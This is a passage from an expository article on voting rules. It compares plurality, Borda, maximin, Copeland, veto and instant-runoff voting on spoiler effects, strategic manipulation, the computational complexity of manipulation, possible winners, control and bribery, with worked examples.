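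Maximin and Copeland are Condorcet-consistent, so by this definition they have a spoiler effect exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Only two of the elections in the data lacked one, which implies a rate of about 0.5 percent for both rules.

In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) removed losing candidates one at a time in three collections of ballots. The table gives the share of contests in which no removal changed the result.

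| Rule | 1,070 Scottish local elections | 2,581 small-group deliberations | 48 figure skating competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 93% | 90% | 100% |
| Borda | 84% | 78% | 96% |
| Plurality | 68% | 74% | 96% |

Delemazure did not test maximin or Copeland, but both elect the same candidate as ranked pairs whenever there is a Condorcet winner. The deliberations had only five voters each, so their results may not apply to large elections. The Scottish figures include only voters who ranked every candidate.

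Similarly, a larger study, the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, found that instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods were the least susceptible to various kinds of spoiler effect. It covers nearly 4,000 real elections and more than 60 million simulated ones, according to McCormick's *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting* (2025).

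None of the Scottish elections contained perfect clones, even though parties often ran several candidates. Delemazure also proved that with four or more candidates, ranked pairs and instant-runoff voting can lose their protection against clones if even a tiny share of voters rank someone between two near-clones. Still, both rules did better than Borda and plurality on pairs of Scottish candidates that at most 20 percent of voters ranked someone between. Removing one of the pair either left the winner unchanged or made the other win in its place in 94 percent of cases under ranked pairs and instant-runoff voting, compared with 84 percent under Borda and plurality.

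## How open each rule is to strategic voting

Theorists call it manipulation when voters misreport their rankings and get a winner they like better. In the 36-voter election, plurality elects a with 15 first places, although 20 voters prefer b to a. Candidate b has eight first places and needs 16 to win, so eight more of those 20 voters would have to put b first. Under Borda, b leads d by 75 points to 73, and one voter can change the winner. If one of the five aedbc voters, who prefer d to b, casts daecb instead, d wins by 75 to 74.

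### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that every reasonable voting rule is open to strategic voting. If a rule for three or more candidates always returns a single winner and lets every candidate win in some profile, then either some voter can gain by misreporting their ranking in some profile, or the rule is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's first choice always wins.

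Zwicker's proof, in the handbook of Brandt and colleagues, finds the dictator by repeatedly splitting the electorate. It assumes that no voter can ever gain by misreporting. A group can block b with a if b never wins when everyone in the group ranks a above b. A dictating group can block any candidate with any other.

1. The rule must satisfy the Pareto property, so all the voters together form a dictating group.
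2. Split a dictating group into two parts, Y and Z. Let Y vote abc, Z vote cab and everyone else bca, with any other candidates below these three. Candidate b can't win, because the whole group ranks a above b. So a or c wins.
3. If a wins, it wins although only Y ranks it above c, and it follows that Y can block c with a in every profile. If c wins, it wins although only Z ranks it above b, so Z can block b with c.
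4. A group that can block one candidate with one other turns out to be a dictating group. So Y or Z is one, and the splitting can go on until a single voter is left.

The ballots in step 2 are the ones from Condorcet's paradox, with groups in place of single voters.

Allowing ties does little to prevent strategic voting. Duggan and Schwartz (2000) considered anonymous rules under which every candidate can win alone and no voter can gain by misreporting, whether voters judge a tie by its best member or by its worst. They showed that such a rule must include among the winners every candidate whom any voter ranks first. In the 36-voter election, all five candidates would tie.

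Restricting the rankings that voters may hold can remove the incentive to vote strategically. Zwicker imagines five friends choosing the length of a hike, each with an ideal length and liking other lengths less the further they are from it. If they take the average of the lengths they name, the friend who wants the longest hike can raise it by naming an absurdly high number. If they take the median, which is also the Condorcet winner, nobody gains by exaggerating. But one voter whose preferences don't fit this pattern is enough to remove the guarantee, and there may be no such pattern when the candidates are people. All the rules compared here are therefore open to manipulation, and they can differ only in degree.

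### Two manipulations with seven ballots

In an example from Zwicker, three voters rank the candidates debca, two rank them ecadb and two rank them abcde. Candidate e wins under both Copeland and Borda, but under each rule a single voter can change the winner to d by misreporting their ranking.

| Candidate | Copeland wins, sincere | Wins if one abcde voter casts edcba | Borda points, sincere | Points if one debca voter casts dbcae |
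|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| d | 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| e | 3 | 3 | 17 | 14 |

Under Copeland, a voter with the ranking abcde gains by reversing the whole ballot. Candidate d was losing to a and c by 4 to 3, and the reversed ballot makes d win both contests. It also moves a vote from d to e, but d still beats e by 4 to 3 instead of 5 to 2. Candidate d now beats every other candidate, so the voter gets their fourth choice instead of their fifth.

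The Borda manipulation is burying, which means ranking a strong rival below its place in the voter's true ranking. If the debca voter moves e from second place to last, e loses three points and d, the voter's favorite, wins. An abcde voter can't bury e, who is already last, but can also make d win by ranking d first.

Reversing a sincere ballot never helps the voter under Borda. A candidate in place *k* gets *m* − *k* points from the sincere ballot and *k* − 1 from the reversed one, a change of 2*k* − *m* − 1. This change is larger for candidates lower on the sincere ballot, so anyone the voter prefers to the winner falls further behind. If the abcde voter reversed the ballot, for example, e's lead over d would grow from one point to three. The same argument covers every positional scoring rule, except that under some of them the gap may stay the same.

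Gains from reversing a ballot are linked to the no-show paradox. If a rule always returns one winner and satisfies participation, a sincere ballot is never worse for the voter than staying at home. A reversed ballot is never better than staying at home, because it would be sincere for someone with the opposite ranking, so reversing can't beat voting sincerely. Sanver and Zwicker proved in 2009 that with four or more candidates and enough voters, every Condorcet-consistent rule that always returns a single winner sometimes rewards a reversal. The abcde voter would also have done better by staying at home than by voting sincerely, since d and e would then tie under Copeland-1/2.

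Plurality elects d from the same ballots, with three first places to two each for a and e. No single voter can profitably make another candidate the sole winner. A voter who wants d to lose already ranks someone else first, so changing that vote can at most create a tie with d. But if both ecadb voters rank a first instead, a beats d by 4 to 3, an outcome they both prefer. Studies of large elections therefore look at groups of voters.

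### When all rankings are equally likely

The usual measure is the share of profiles open to coalitional manipulation. A profile is open to manipulation if a group of voters of any size, all of whom prefer another candidate to the sincere winner, can elect that candidate while everyone else votes sincerely.

Under impartial culture, where every voter picks a ranking at random, this measure hardly distinguishes between the rules. Kim and Roush showed in 1996 that for many of them the share tends to 1 as the electorate grows. Random ballots leave the candidates almost level, so a coalition of nearly half the electorate can overturn almost any lead. With 10,000 voters and five candidates, for example, the plurality winner has only a little over 2,000 first places, while about 5,000 voters prefer any given rival to the winner. Limiting the size of the coalition doesn't distinguish between the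 rules either. Durand cites a 2023 result by Xia that for many standard rules the chance of success grows at the same rate, in proportion to the size limit divided by the square root of the number of voters, until it levels off.

Veto is an exception. Take 1,000 voters and five candidates, and suppose 500 of the voters want to replace the winner x with y. The other 500 put y last about 200 times, each of the three remaining candidates about 100 times, and x never. To raise every other candidate to y's 200 last places, the coalition needs to put x last 200 times and each of the other three 100 times. This would take all 500 of its votes, so whether it succeeds depends on chance variation in the votes, and the limiting probability of success stays below 1.

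### One favored ranking

Durand's 2026 study avoids this problem by adding a parameter, theta, to the model. Each voter adopts one particular ranking with probability theta and otherwise picks a ranking at random, so theta measures how far the electorate leans towards that ranking. Williamson and Sargent introduced this model in 1967. Apart from complications over ties when there are few candidates, every standard rule Durand studied has a threshold value of theta. As the electorate grows, the share of profiles open to coalitional manipulation tends to 1 if theta is below the threshold and to 0 if it is above. Convergence is exponentially fast in both cases, so the limit is a fair guide to large electorates unless theta is close to the threshold.

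Plurality has the simplest calculation, which *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) had already given. Let x be the top candidate in the favored ranking. On average, x has a share theta + (1 − theta)/*m* of the first places, and a share (1 − theta)/2 of the voters prefer a given rival to x. The coalition of these voters wins if its share is larger than x's, which happens when theta is below (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2).

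For maximin, suppose x wins and a coalition wants y. Its members already rank y above x, so they can't raise y's support against x, and y's score can't exceed that number. Their only hope is to drag x's score down to it by ranking some third candidate z above x. Even then, every voter who sincerely ranks x above both y and z still supports x against z. So the attempt fails if

voters who rank x above both y and z > voters who rank y above x

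A candidate who meets this condition for every choice of y and z, including y = z, is a pair-safe Condorcet winner. Such a candidate wins under maximin, and no coalition can prevent it. In the model, the left side is theta + (1 − theta)/3 and the right side is (1 − theta)/2, so the condition holds when theta is above 1/7. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of candidates, because the condition involves only three of them. Below 1/7, the coalition succeeds by ranking y first and x last.

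Copeland needs more protection because it ignores how badly a candidate loses. An example with 21 voters shows the difference:

- Two voters each rank bacde, badec and baecd.
- Five voters each rank cabde, dabec and eabcd.

All 21 voters rank candidate a second. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner, beating b by 15 to 6 and each of c, d and e by 16 to 5. If the six voters who rank b first move a to the bottom of their ballots, c, d and e each beat a by 11 to 10. These three also form a cycle among themselves, so each has two wins. Candidate a has one win and b has three, so Copeland elects b. Borda also switches from a to b, by 54 points to 45. Maximin still elects a, whose lowest support in any pairwise contest is 10 votes. Candidate b has only six votes against a, and the six manipulators can't add to that because they already rank b above a.

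A Condorcet winner is safe from strategic voting under Copeland and every other Condorcet-consistent rule if, for every pair of rivals, more than half of the voters rank it above both. In the model, this condition requires theta above 1/4. With five or more candidates, Copeland is open to manipulation whenever theta is below 1/4. With three or four, a coalition that undoes the Condorcet winner's victories often produces only a tie, so the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. With four candidates, it also depends on alpha and on whether the number of voters is odd or even.

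Under Borda, a coalition member can give y a lead of *m* − 1 points over x by ranking y first and x last, while the sincere random ballots that favor x give it an average lead of only (*m* + 1)/3 points over y. The voters with the favored ranking can't offset this if y is second on it, because each of them gives x a lead of only one point. The threshold is therefore (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 1), which approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows. Under veto, the threshold is 1 for any number of candidates, because the favored ballots all put the same candidate last and give the others equal scores. They also reduce the number of coalition ballots needed to put that candidate last.

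| Rule | Threshold for theta | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 6 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1/7 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Copeland | 1/4 (five or more) | depends on ties | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plurality | (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2) | 0.143 | 0.231 | 0.25 | 0.286 |
| Borda | (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.727 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

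A low threshold is good because even a slight lean in the electorate then makes the rule safe from strategic voting. Plurality starts level with maximin and matches Copeland at six candidates. Copeland is better than plurality only with seven or more, so following majorities is not enough to make a rule resistant. Instant-runoff voting has the lowest threshold of these rules, 0, although it isn't monotonic. This is because x has an above-average share of the first places among the remaining candidates, however many have dropped out, and a coalition can't change that.

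### Tests on film ratings and election ballots

Durand claims only that the model puts the rules in the right order, not that real voters choose between one fixed ranking and pure chance. The 2026 study tests this claim on two collections of preferences. The Netflix data consist of 11,215 profiles made by slightly altering 2,243 real ones, with three to 11 candidates and between 1,000 and 91,880 voters. The FairVote data come from political elections and consist of 10,044 profiles made from 162 real ones, so they contain much less independent evidence than their size suggests.

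With five candidates, the predicted order of the rules closely matched the observed one in both collections, even though the FairVote profiles were much less open to manipulation overall. This match is impressive because the model has no parameter to adjust apart from the number of candidates. Rules with the same threshold also behaved alike. Maximin, ranked pairs and two relatives all have a threshold of 1/7, and their manipulability rates differed by less than half a percentage point in profiles with five or more candidates. Those rates were also close to the share of profiles without a pair-safe Condorcet winner, so the argument about x, y and z seems to explain most of maximin's resistance to manipulation in practice. In the Netflix data, plurality matched maximin at three candidates and became worse than Copeland as the number of candidates grew, as predicted. The rate for instant-runoff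 voting stayed below 12 percent throughout.

Veto fitted the model's predictions less well. With many candidates it was more open to manipulation than Borda, as the model predicts, but with few candidates it was less open to manipulation than predicted. It was also almost indistinguishable from an elimination rule based on last places, even though that rule has a lower threshold. Durand suspects that the mismatch comes from how the model treats the bottom of the favored ranking. The model gives the strongest candidate as many last places as the mediocre ones, which is hardly realistic.

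Many FairVote ballots were incomplete, and Durand filled in the missing places at random. Burying happens at the bottom of the ballot, so this random filling may affect the figures for Borda and veto more than those for plurality. The algorithms were inconclusive for about 4 percent of the FairVote profiles under Copeland. The study also leaves out approval voting and other methods that don't use rankings.

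Earlier studies reached similar conclusions about instant-runoff voting. Chamberlin, Cohen and Coombs examined five presidential elections of the American Psychological Association in 1984, and many studies since then have found instant-runoff voting the most resistant of the classical rules to strategic voting.

### What voters would have to know

A profile counts as open to manipulation even if the coalition would need thousands of members who have never met. The measure doesn't take into account whether they know how others will vote, whether they can agree on a plan, or whether anyone will respond. Durand accepts that critics can object to this, but gives an interpretation of the measure that avoids the objection. After the count, sincere voters may see that they could have had a better result, and feel that they lost the election because they voted honestly.

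Some manipulations are also much harder to carry out than others. Under plurality, the coalition only has to agree on one candidate. In the 21-voter election, the six manipulators succeed under Copeland only because their ballots differ in the lower places. If all six cast bcdea, c also gets three wins and ties with b.

Burying can easily go wrong. In the 36-voter election, the two dbcea voters can elect their favorite under Borda by moving b from second place to fourth. If both cast dceba, d wins with 73 points. But if they move b to last place and both cast dceab, their own last choice, a, wins with 74. Opponents can also respond strategically. In the seven-voter election, after a debca voter buries e, the two ecadb voters can both cast ceabd to elect c, whom they prefer to d. The voter who buried e then gets a fourth choice instead of a second.

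Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured how well a single voter can manipulate an election with incomplete knowledge. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to choose a ballot, given one voter's preferences and one kind of information about the election, such as the candidates' first-place totals, the table of margins, or only the sincere winners. The elections had five to 21 voters and three to six candidates. Borda was highly manipulable even on limited information. Instant-runoff voting was not, although a voter who knew every ballot could gain quite a lot by manipulating it. Across the three models of preferences they used, maximin and a related Condorcet method, Split Cycle, were the least manipulable of eight rules.

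Copeland and veto were not among the eight rules tested, and a network trained on a huge number of simulated elections is a doubtful substitute for a committee member. Still, Borda does badly and maximin does well in both this test and Durand's, although the two differ in almost every respect. This test has one manipulator in a small committee, while Durand's has a coalition in a large electorate. How hard it is to compute a successful manipulation is a separate question.

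Real voters sometimes coordinate very well. The handbook of Brandt and colleagues retells a case that Pliny the Younger described in AD 105, when the Roman Senate had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute some prisoners. Acquittal had the most supporters but no majority. A senator who wanted harsh punishment had the death penalty withdrawn, its supporters moved to banishment, and banishment won.

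France elects its president in two rounds. In 2002, many supporters of small left-wing parties reportedly voted for them in the first round because they assumed that the Socialist Lionel Jospin would reach the second anyway. Instead, the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen finished ahead of Jospin and reached the second round, where he lost to Jacques Chirac, who took more than 82 percent of the vote.

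## How hard it is to compute winners, manipulations and outcomes from partial ballots

A voter who wants to manipulate an election has to find a false ballot that leads to a result they prefer. With ten candidates there are 3,628,800 possible ballots, and with 20 there are more than 2 × 10^18. Whether there is a quicker way than trying them all depends on the voting rule.

A problem counts as easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a ballot that makes x win?" is usually in NP, because such a ballot is itself the proof. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has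 found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists. For coNP-complete problems, the "no" answers have proofs that can be checked in polynomial time, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for these problems either.

### Finding the winner

Winners are easy to compute under every rule compared here. A scoring rule needs one pass through the ballots, which takes about *nm* steps, or 180 in the 36-voter election. For maximin and Copeland, each ballot adds a vote to *m*(*m* − 1)/2 head-to-head contests, so building the table of margins takes about *nm*² steps.

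Some other majoritarian rules are much harder to compute. Kemeny's rule, for example, chooses a ranking that minimizes pairwise disagreements with the ballots. Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel proved in 2005 that deciding whether a candidate comes first in an optimal ranking is NP-hard. Even checking whether a given ranking is optimal is coNP-complete, according to *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021).

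Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed a rule in 1876 that elects the candidate who can become the Condorcet winner with the fewest swaps of neighboring candidates on the ballots. Finding the winner under this rule is also NP-hard, as Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe proved in 1997. Maximin elects the candidate who needs the fewest added voters, rather than swaps, to become the Condorcet winner, and that number follows directly from the candidate's worst pairwise margin.

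### A greedy algorithm for one manipulator

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested that computational difficulty might protect elections from strategic voting, which no reasonable rule can rule out. But they also found that a single manipulator who knows all the other ballots has an easy task under plurality, Borda, maximin and Copeland. To elect x, the manipulator can proceed as follows:

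1. Put x first.
2. Look for a remaining candidate who can take the next place without stopping x from winning, and put that candidate there.
3. Repeat until the ballot is full. If nobody fits the next place, no ballot can elect x.

In the seven-voter election from the previous section, three voters submit the ballot debca, two submit ecadb and two submit abcde. Suppose one debca voter wants d to win alone under Borda. The other six ballots give a, c and d 12 points each, b 10 and e 14. The voter puts d first, which brings d to 16 points. Putting e second would give e 17 points and beat d, so the voter puts a there, which gives a 15. Putting e third would tie e with d, so the voter puts c there, which gives c 14. The voter can then put e fourth, which gives e 15, and b last. The resulting ballot, daceb, elects d, although it ranks a, the voter's least favorite candidate, second.

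If the same voter wanted to elect b, the algorithm would stop almost immediately. Ranking b first would give b a total of 14 points, but any candidate the voter ranked second would have at least 15.

The algorithm always finds a ballot that elects x if one exists. Suppose it gets stuck although some ballot P elects x. Let u be the unplaced candidate who stands highest on P. If the algorithm put u in the next free place, only the other unplaced candidates would be below u. They are all below u on P too, so u would score no more than on P. Candidate x is at the top, so x would score at least as much as on P. Since u doesn't defeat x on P, u wouldn't defeat x here either, and the algorithm could have continued.

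The argument requires a rule that elects the candidate with the highest score. Each candidate y's score must depend only on the set of candidates the manipulator ranks below y, and must never fall when that set grows. Under a scoring rule, the size of the set determines y's points. Under maximin and Copeland, the set determines the contests in which y gains a vote.

Small changes to a rule can make it violate these conditions. Chess organizations often break ties by adding up the scores of the opponents a player has defeated. Under Copeland with this tie-break, the order of the candidates near the bottom of a ballot can change the score of one near the top. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulating this version is NP-complete even for one voter. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, report the same for instant-runoff voting and Nanson's rule.

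If a lottery decides ties and the manipulator wants the best result on average, manipulation stays easy for scoring rules but becomes NP-hard for maximin and Copeland.

### Coalitions

With several manipulators, the usual question is whether *t* voters can elect *x* when they know all the other ballots. This is still easy under k-approval, because the coalition only has to count points.

Suppose *t* voters join the 36-voter election and want e to win alone under 3-approval. Candidates a and e have 18 points each, b has 24, c has 25 and d has 23. If every new ballot approves e, e finishes with 18 + *t*. To stay behind e, a can gain at most *t* − 1 points, b *t* − 7, c *t* − 8 and d *t* − 6, a total of 4*t* − 22. Each new ballot must also approve two of these four candidates, which adds 2*t* points, so the coalition needs 4*t* − 22 ≥ 2*t*, or at least 11 voters. Eleven are enough, because they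 can give a ten points, b four, c three and d five, and e then wins with 29 points to 28 for each of the others. To avoid approving a candidate twice on one ballot, they can go round the ballots in turn, assigning all of a's points, then b's, c's and d's. The same counting method works for plurality and veto.

Borda manipulators face a harder task because they must coordinate many different scores across their ballots. Suppose two voters have cast cabd and bcad, so a has three Borda points, b four, c five and d none. Two manipulators want to elect d, and ties are broken in d's favor. They can succeed with the ballots dbac and dacb, which give all four candidates six points. But if the first manipulator casts the obvious ballot, dabc, which gives the most points to the weakest rivals, then a, b and c have five points each and d has three. Even if the second manipulator ranks d first, one of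 those three rivals must come second and finish with seven points to d's six.

Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*, proved that Borda manipulation is NP-complete with only two manipulators. Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger reached the same result that year. Davies and colleagues use a reduction, which turns every case of a known NP-complete problem, here Permutation Sum, into a case of Borda manipulation. The task in Permutation Sum is to decide, given *k* whole numbers X1, ..., Xk that add up to *k*(*k* + 1), whether two rows, each containing the numbers 1 to *k* in some order, can have these numbers as their column sums. For 3, 4 and 5, the rows 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3 are a solution.

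The matching election has *k* + 3 candidates: the manipulators' favorite p, a strong rival r, a weak candidate f, and one candidate xi for each number Xi. The other voters' ballots leave r ahead of p by 2(*k* + 2) points and each xi ahead of p by 2(*k* + 2) − Xi, while f has no more points than p. From here, the manipulators have almost no freedom:

- First place is worth *k* + 2 points, so p can only catch r if both manipulators put p first and r last.
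- Each xi can then take at most Xi points, so together these candidates can take *k*(*k* + 1).
- The places between first and last are worth (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2) points on the two ballots. Candidate f must take the remaining 2(*k* + 1), which requires second place on both.
- The scores 1 to *k* are left on each ballot, and xi must get exactly Xi of these points.

The manipulators can therefore elect p exactly when the Permutation Sum instance has a solution, and their ballots then give the solution. A fast algorithm for manipulating Borda would also solve Permutation Sum quickly.

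*Complexity of Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under Some Common Voting Rules* shows that coalitional manipulation is NP-complete for maximin, even with only two manipulators. For Copeland-alpha, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor proved NP-completeness with two manipulators in 2008 for every rational alpha strictly between 0 and 1 except 1/2. They extended the result to alpha = 0 and alpha = 1 in 2010. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) still excludes alpha = 1/2 when it states the combined result.

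The literature is inconsistent about alpha = 1/2, the most common version of Copeland. Conitzer and Walsh's table lists this case as solvable in polynomial time, but their text includes Copeland among the rules that are hard for two manipulators, and the 2008 proof they cite does not cover alpha = 1/2. It is safest to treat this case as unsettled.

### Weighted votes

All these hardness results require the number of candidates to grow. If that number is fixed, a coalition can try every combination of ballots, because only the number of members casting each ballot matters. For instance, ten manipulators and three candidates allow only 3,003 combinations.

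This shortcut fails if votes have different weights, as they do at shareholder meetings. Suppose three candidates compete under veto, and a voter with weight 21 has ranked a last. Four manipulators with weights 6, 10, 12 and 16 want a to win alone, so b and c must each be ranked last by manipulators with a total weight of at least 22. The four weights add up to 44, so the manipulators must split into two groups of equal weight, which they can do with 6 + 16 and 10 + 12. Deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is an NP-complete problem called Partition, so manipulating veto with weighted votes is NP-complete even with three candidates. If the weights are small, however, a standard algorithm solves the problem quickly.

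Plurality is easy to manipulate because every manipulator votes for x. Conitzer and Walsh report that all other scoring rules are NP-hard to manipulate with weighted votes and three or more candidates. *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* proves that four candidates are enough to make maximin and Copeland hard. With three, maximin is easy. Copeland with three candidates is hard only when alpha is 0 if the manipulators need a sole winner, but it is hard for every alpha except 1 if a tie for first is enough.

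### Hard in the worst case, easy in practice

NP-hardness means that every known algorithm is slow on some elections, but those elections may not arise in practice, and the evidence for Borda suggests that they are rare. Davies and colleagues tested an algorithm called Average Fit, which gives high scores to the candidates that can gain the most points per remaining ballot without overtaking the manipulators' favorite. In 32,502 elections with random ballots and four to 128 candidates, Average Fit used the fewest possible manipulators 99 percent of the time. It did equally well in 31,529 elections in which voters tended to share rankings.

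In an older method, Reverse, each manipulator ranks the favorite first and the others from weakest to strongest. Reverse found the smallest successful coalition in only about three quarters of the elections, but it never needs more than one extra manipulator. A coalition that can't solve the NP-hard problem can therefore succeed by adding one more member.

Conitzer and Walsh describe similar results for other rules. Manipulating veto with weighted votes was easy in experiments, except in artificial elections where the votes were almost perfectly balanced. Instant-runoff voting is NP-hard to manipulate even for one voter, but an algorithm often found manipulations quickly in elections with hundreds of candidates.

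The theoretical results are therefore a poor reason to choose one rule over another. Computing a manipulation is NP-hard under Borda with two manipulators and easy under plurality with any number, yet Borda was much more open to strategic voting than plurality in the previous section's comparisons.

### Possible and necessary winners

Election officials, too, often have incomplete information. Each voter may have revealed only part of a ranking, for instance that a is above b and c. A completion fills in the rest of every ballot. A candidate is a possible winner if they win in at least one completion, and a necessary winner if they win in all of them.

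In the 36-voter election, suppose the two dbcea voters have revealed only that they rank d first. Under Borda, d has 73 points, and the other candidates have at least 72 (a), 69 (b), 68 (e) and 66 (c). Each of these four can gain up to six more points from the two ballots, so c can't catch d. If both voters complete their ballots as dbcea, b wins. Completing them as debca elects e, as dceba elects d, and as dabce elects a. Two incomplete ballots out of 36 leave four possible winners and no necessary winner.

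Coalitional manipulation is a special case of the possible winner problem in which the manipulators' ballots are blank and the other voters' ballots are complete (Han, Marian and Xia, 2023, *Determining Winners in Elections with Absent Votes*). Because coalitional manipulation is hard for Borda and maximin, the possible winner problem must be hard for them too. Xia and Conitzer proved that the possible winner problem is also NP-complete for Copeland.

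Betzler and Dorn determined the complexity of the possible winner problem for almost all pure scoring rules in 2010, and Baumeister and Rothe completed the classification two years later. A scoring rule is pure if adding a candidate inserts one score into the vector and leaves the other scores unchanged. The problem is solvable in polynomial time for plurality and veto, and NP-complete for all other pure scoring rules, including k-approval for any fixed *k* of at least 2.

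Under plurality, one can test whether a candidate x can win by giving x every first place that the partial ballots allow, then trying to distribute the remaining first places so that no rival gets more than x. This is a matching problem, which fast algorithms can solve. Under 2-approval, each ballot gives points to two candidates, and a partial ballot may restrict which pairs are possible. A coalition with blank ballots can approve any combination of candidates, which explains why manipulation is easy under k-approval although the possible winner problem is hard.

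Necessary winners are easier to find. Under a scoring rule, x is not a necessary winner if some completion of the ballots puts a rival y ahead. We can test each rival by completing every ballot so that y gains as much as possible on x, then adding up the gains. Each ballot can be completed independently of the others, and there are only *m* − 1 rivals to test. Xia and Conitzer found a similar test for maximin that also checks each pairwise contest in which x might do badly.

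For Copeland, however, the necessary winner problem is coNP-complete. A rival's score depends on many pairwise contests, and a completion that helps it in one may hurt it in another. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* shows that, for every alpha, it is also coNP-hard for a single manipulator to find a ballot that elects x however the other ballots are completed, even if each of those ballots leaves at most ten pairs of candidates undecided.

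When some ballots are still missing, the public wants to know who can still win, so it helps if this is easy to compute. Han and colleagues mention New York's 2021 primary, which took a month to certify because there were so many absentee ballots. They study elections in which each ballot lists only the voter's top few candidates and some ballots are missing. If voters list two or more candidates, deciding whether a given candidate can still win is NP-complete for maximin and Copeland, but easy for scoring rules that give every listed place below first the same number of points. It is also easy for any of these rules when either the number of candidates or the number of missing ballots has a fixed limit.

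### How much voters have to communicate

Rules also differ in how much information they need from voters. With ten candidates, naming a first choice takes four bits, while a full ranking takes 22. Conitzer and Sandholm calculated in 2005 how the total number of bits grows in the worst case when officials ask voters questions one at a time and stop as soon as they know the winner.

With *n* voters and *m* candidates, plurality needs on the order of *n* log *m* bits of communication. Veto needs no more than that, because each voter only has to name their last choice, and the same is true of k-approval when *k* is fixed. Borda and Copeland need on the order of *nm* log *m* bits, about as much as sending every ranking in full. For maximin, the proven bounds are on the order of *nm* and *nm* log *m*. Rules based on pairwise majorities therefore don't clearly need fewer bits than Borda, even though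 Copeland ignores the size of each majority. For a human voter, the effort of ranking 20 candidates probably matters more than the effort of sending the ranking.

### Adding and deleting voters or candidates

The person running an election, called the chair, might influence the result without changing any ballots, by adding or deleting a limited number of voters or candidates. *Control in Computational Social Choice* (Chen, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2025) surveys this kind of attack, known as control. The chair tries to make a favorite win in constructive control, or to stop a candidate from winning in destructive control.

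Under plurality, adding or deleting voters is easy for the chair, who can add the favorite's supporters or remove the supporters of whoever is ahead. Adding or deleting candidates is NP-hard, whether the chair wants to make a candidate win (constructive control) or keep one from winning (destructive control), because one change can redistribute first places among several other candidates. For Borda, Chen and colleagues report that all four kinds of constructive control are NP-hard, while the four destructive kinds are easy.

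The formula for Borda scores explains much of this. To stop y from winning by deleting candidates, the chair only has to put some rival x ahead of y. Each other candidate z adds N(x, z) − N(y, z) to x's lead over y, whoever else is running, so the chair deletes the candidates who reduce that lead most. In the 36-voter election, c adds 17 − 23 = −6 to d's lead over b, so deleting c turns b's two-point lead into a four-point lead for d. To elect a favorite, the chair needs a single set of deletions that puts the favorite ahead of every rival, which is much harder to find.

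Faliszewski and colleagues (2009) analysed Copeland in full and showed that control by adding or deleting voters is NP-hard for every rational alpha, whether the chair wants to make a candidate win (constructive control) or prevent a candidate from winning (destructive control). Destructive control through candidates is easy, while constructive control through a limited number of candidates is NP-hard. If the chair can add unlimited candidates, constructive control is easy for alpha = 0 and for Llull's rule (alpha = 1), but NP-hard for every value in between. This resistance is the clearest advantage of the usual version with alpha = 1/2.

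Maximin is also hard to control by adding voters. But deleting candidates to elect x is easy, because deletions never lower anyone's maximin score. The chair can try each score that x might reach as a target. For each target, the chair deletes every candidate against whom x has less support than the target, then deletes every rival who scores above it, repeating until no such rival is left. Every deletion is necessary, so the deleted candidates form the smallest set for that target.

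Hemaspaandra and colleagues classified the complexity of constructive control by adding voters for pure scoring rules. Under *k*-approval, the problem is easy for *k* ≤ 3 and NP-complete for *k* ≥ 4. A chair who wants candidate *x* to win should add only ballots that approve *x*. When *k* = 3, each such ballot also helps a pair of rivals, so choosing the ballots is a matching problem. When *k* = 4, each ballot helps three rivals, and matching in threes is NP-complete.

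Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026) compare the types of control in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*. The 44 standard types also include dividing the voters or candidates into groups. Two types collapse if the chair can succeed with one in exactly the same cases as with the other, and otherwise they separate. Earlier work had shown that seven pairs collapse under every voting rule, so some researchers had unknowingly proved the same theorem twice.

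Chavrimootoo and colleagues found 64 new collapses and 1,901 new separations between control types across seven voting systems, including Llull's rule and Copeland. They also proved that a constructive control type never collapses with a destructive one under any rule, because with one candidate, one voter and nothing to add or delete, exactly one of the two goals is already met. A separation does not imply a difference in difficulty, since both types can be NP-complete.

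### Bribery

In the bribery problem, a briber can rewrite a limited number of ballots and must choose which voters to pay. The problem is easy under plurality, because the briber can keep buying votes from whoever is ahead. In the 36-voter election, a leads b by 15 to 8, so buying four of a's voters elects b by 12 to 11. Bribery is also easy under veto and 2-approval, but it is NP-hard under Borda, maximin and *k*-approval when *k* is at least 3. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard under Copeland for every rational alpha.

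### Elections with parties

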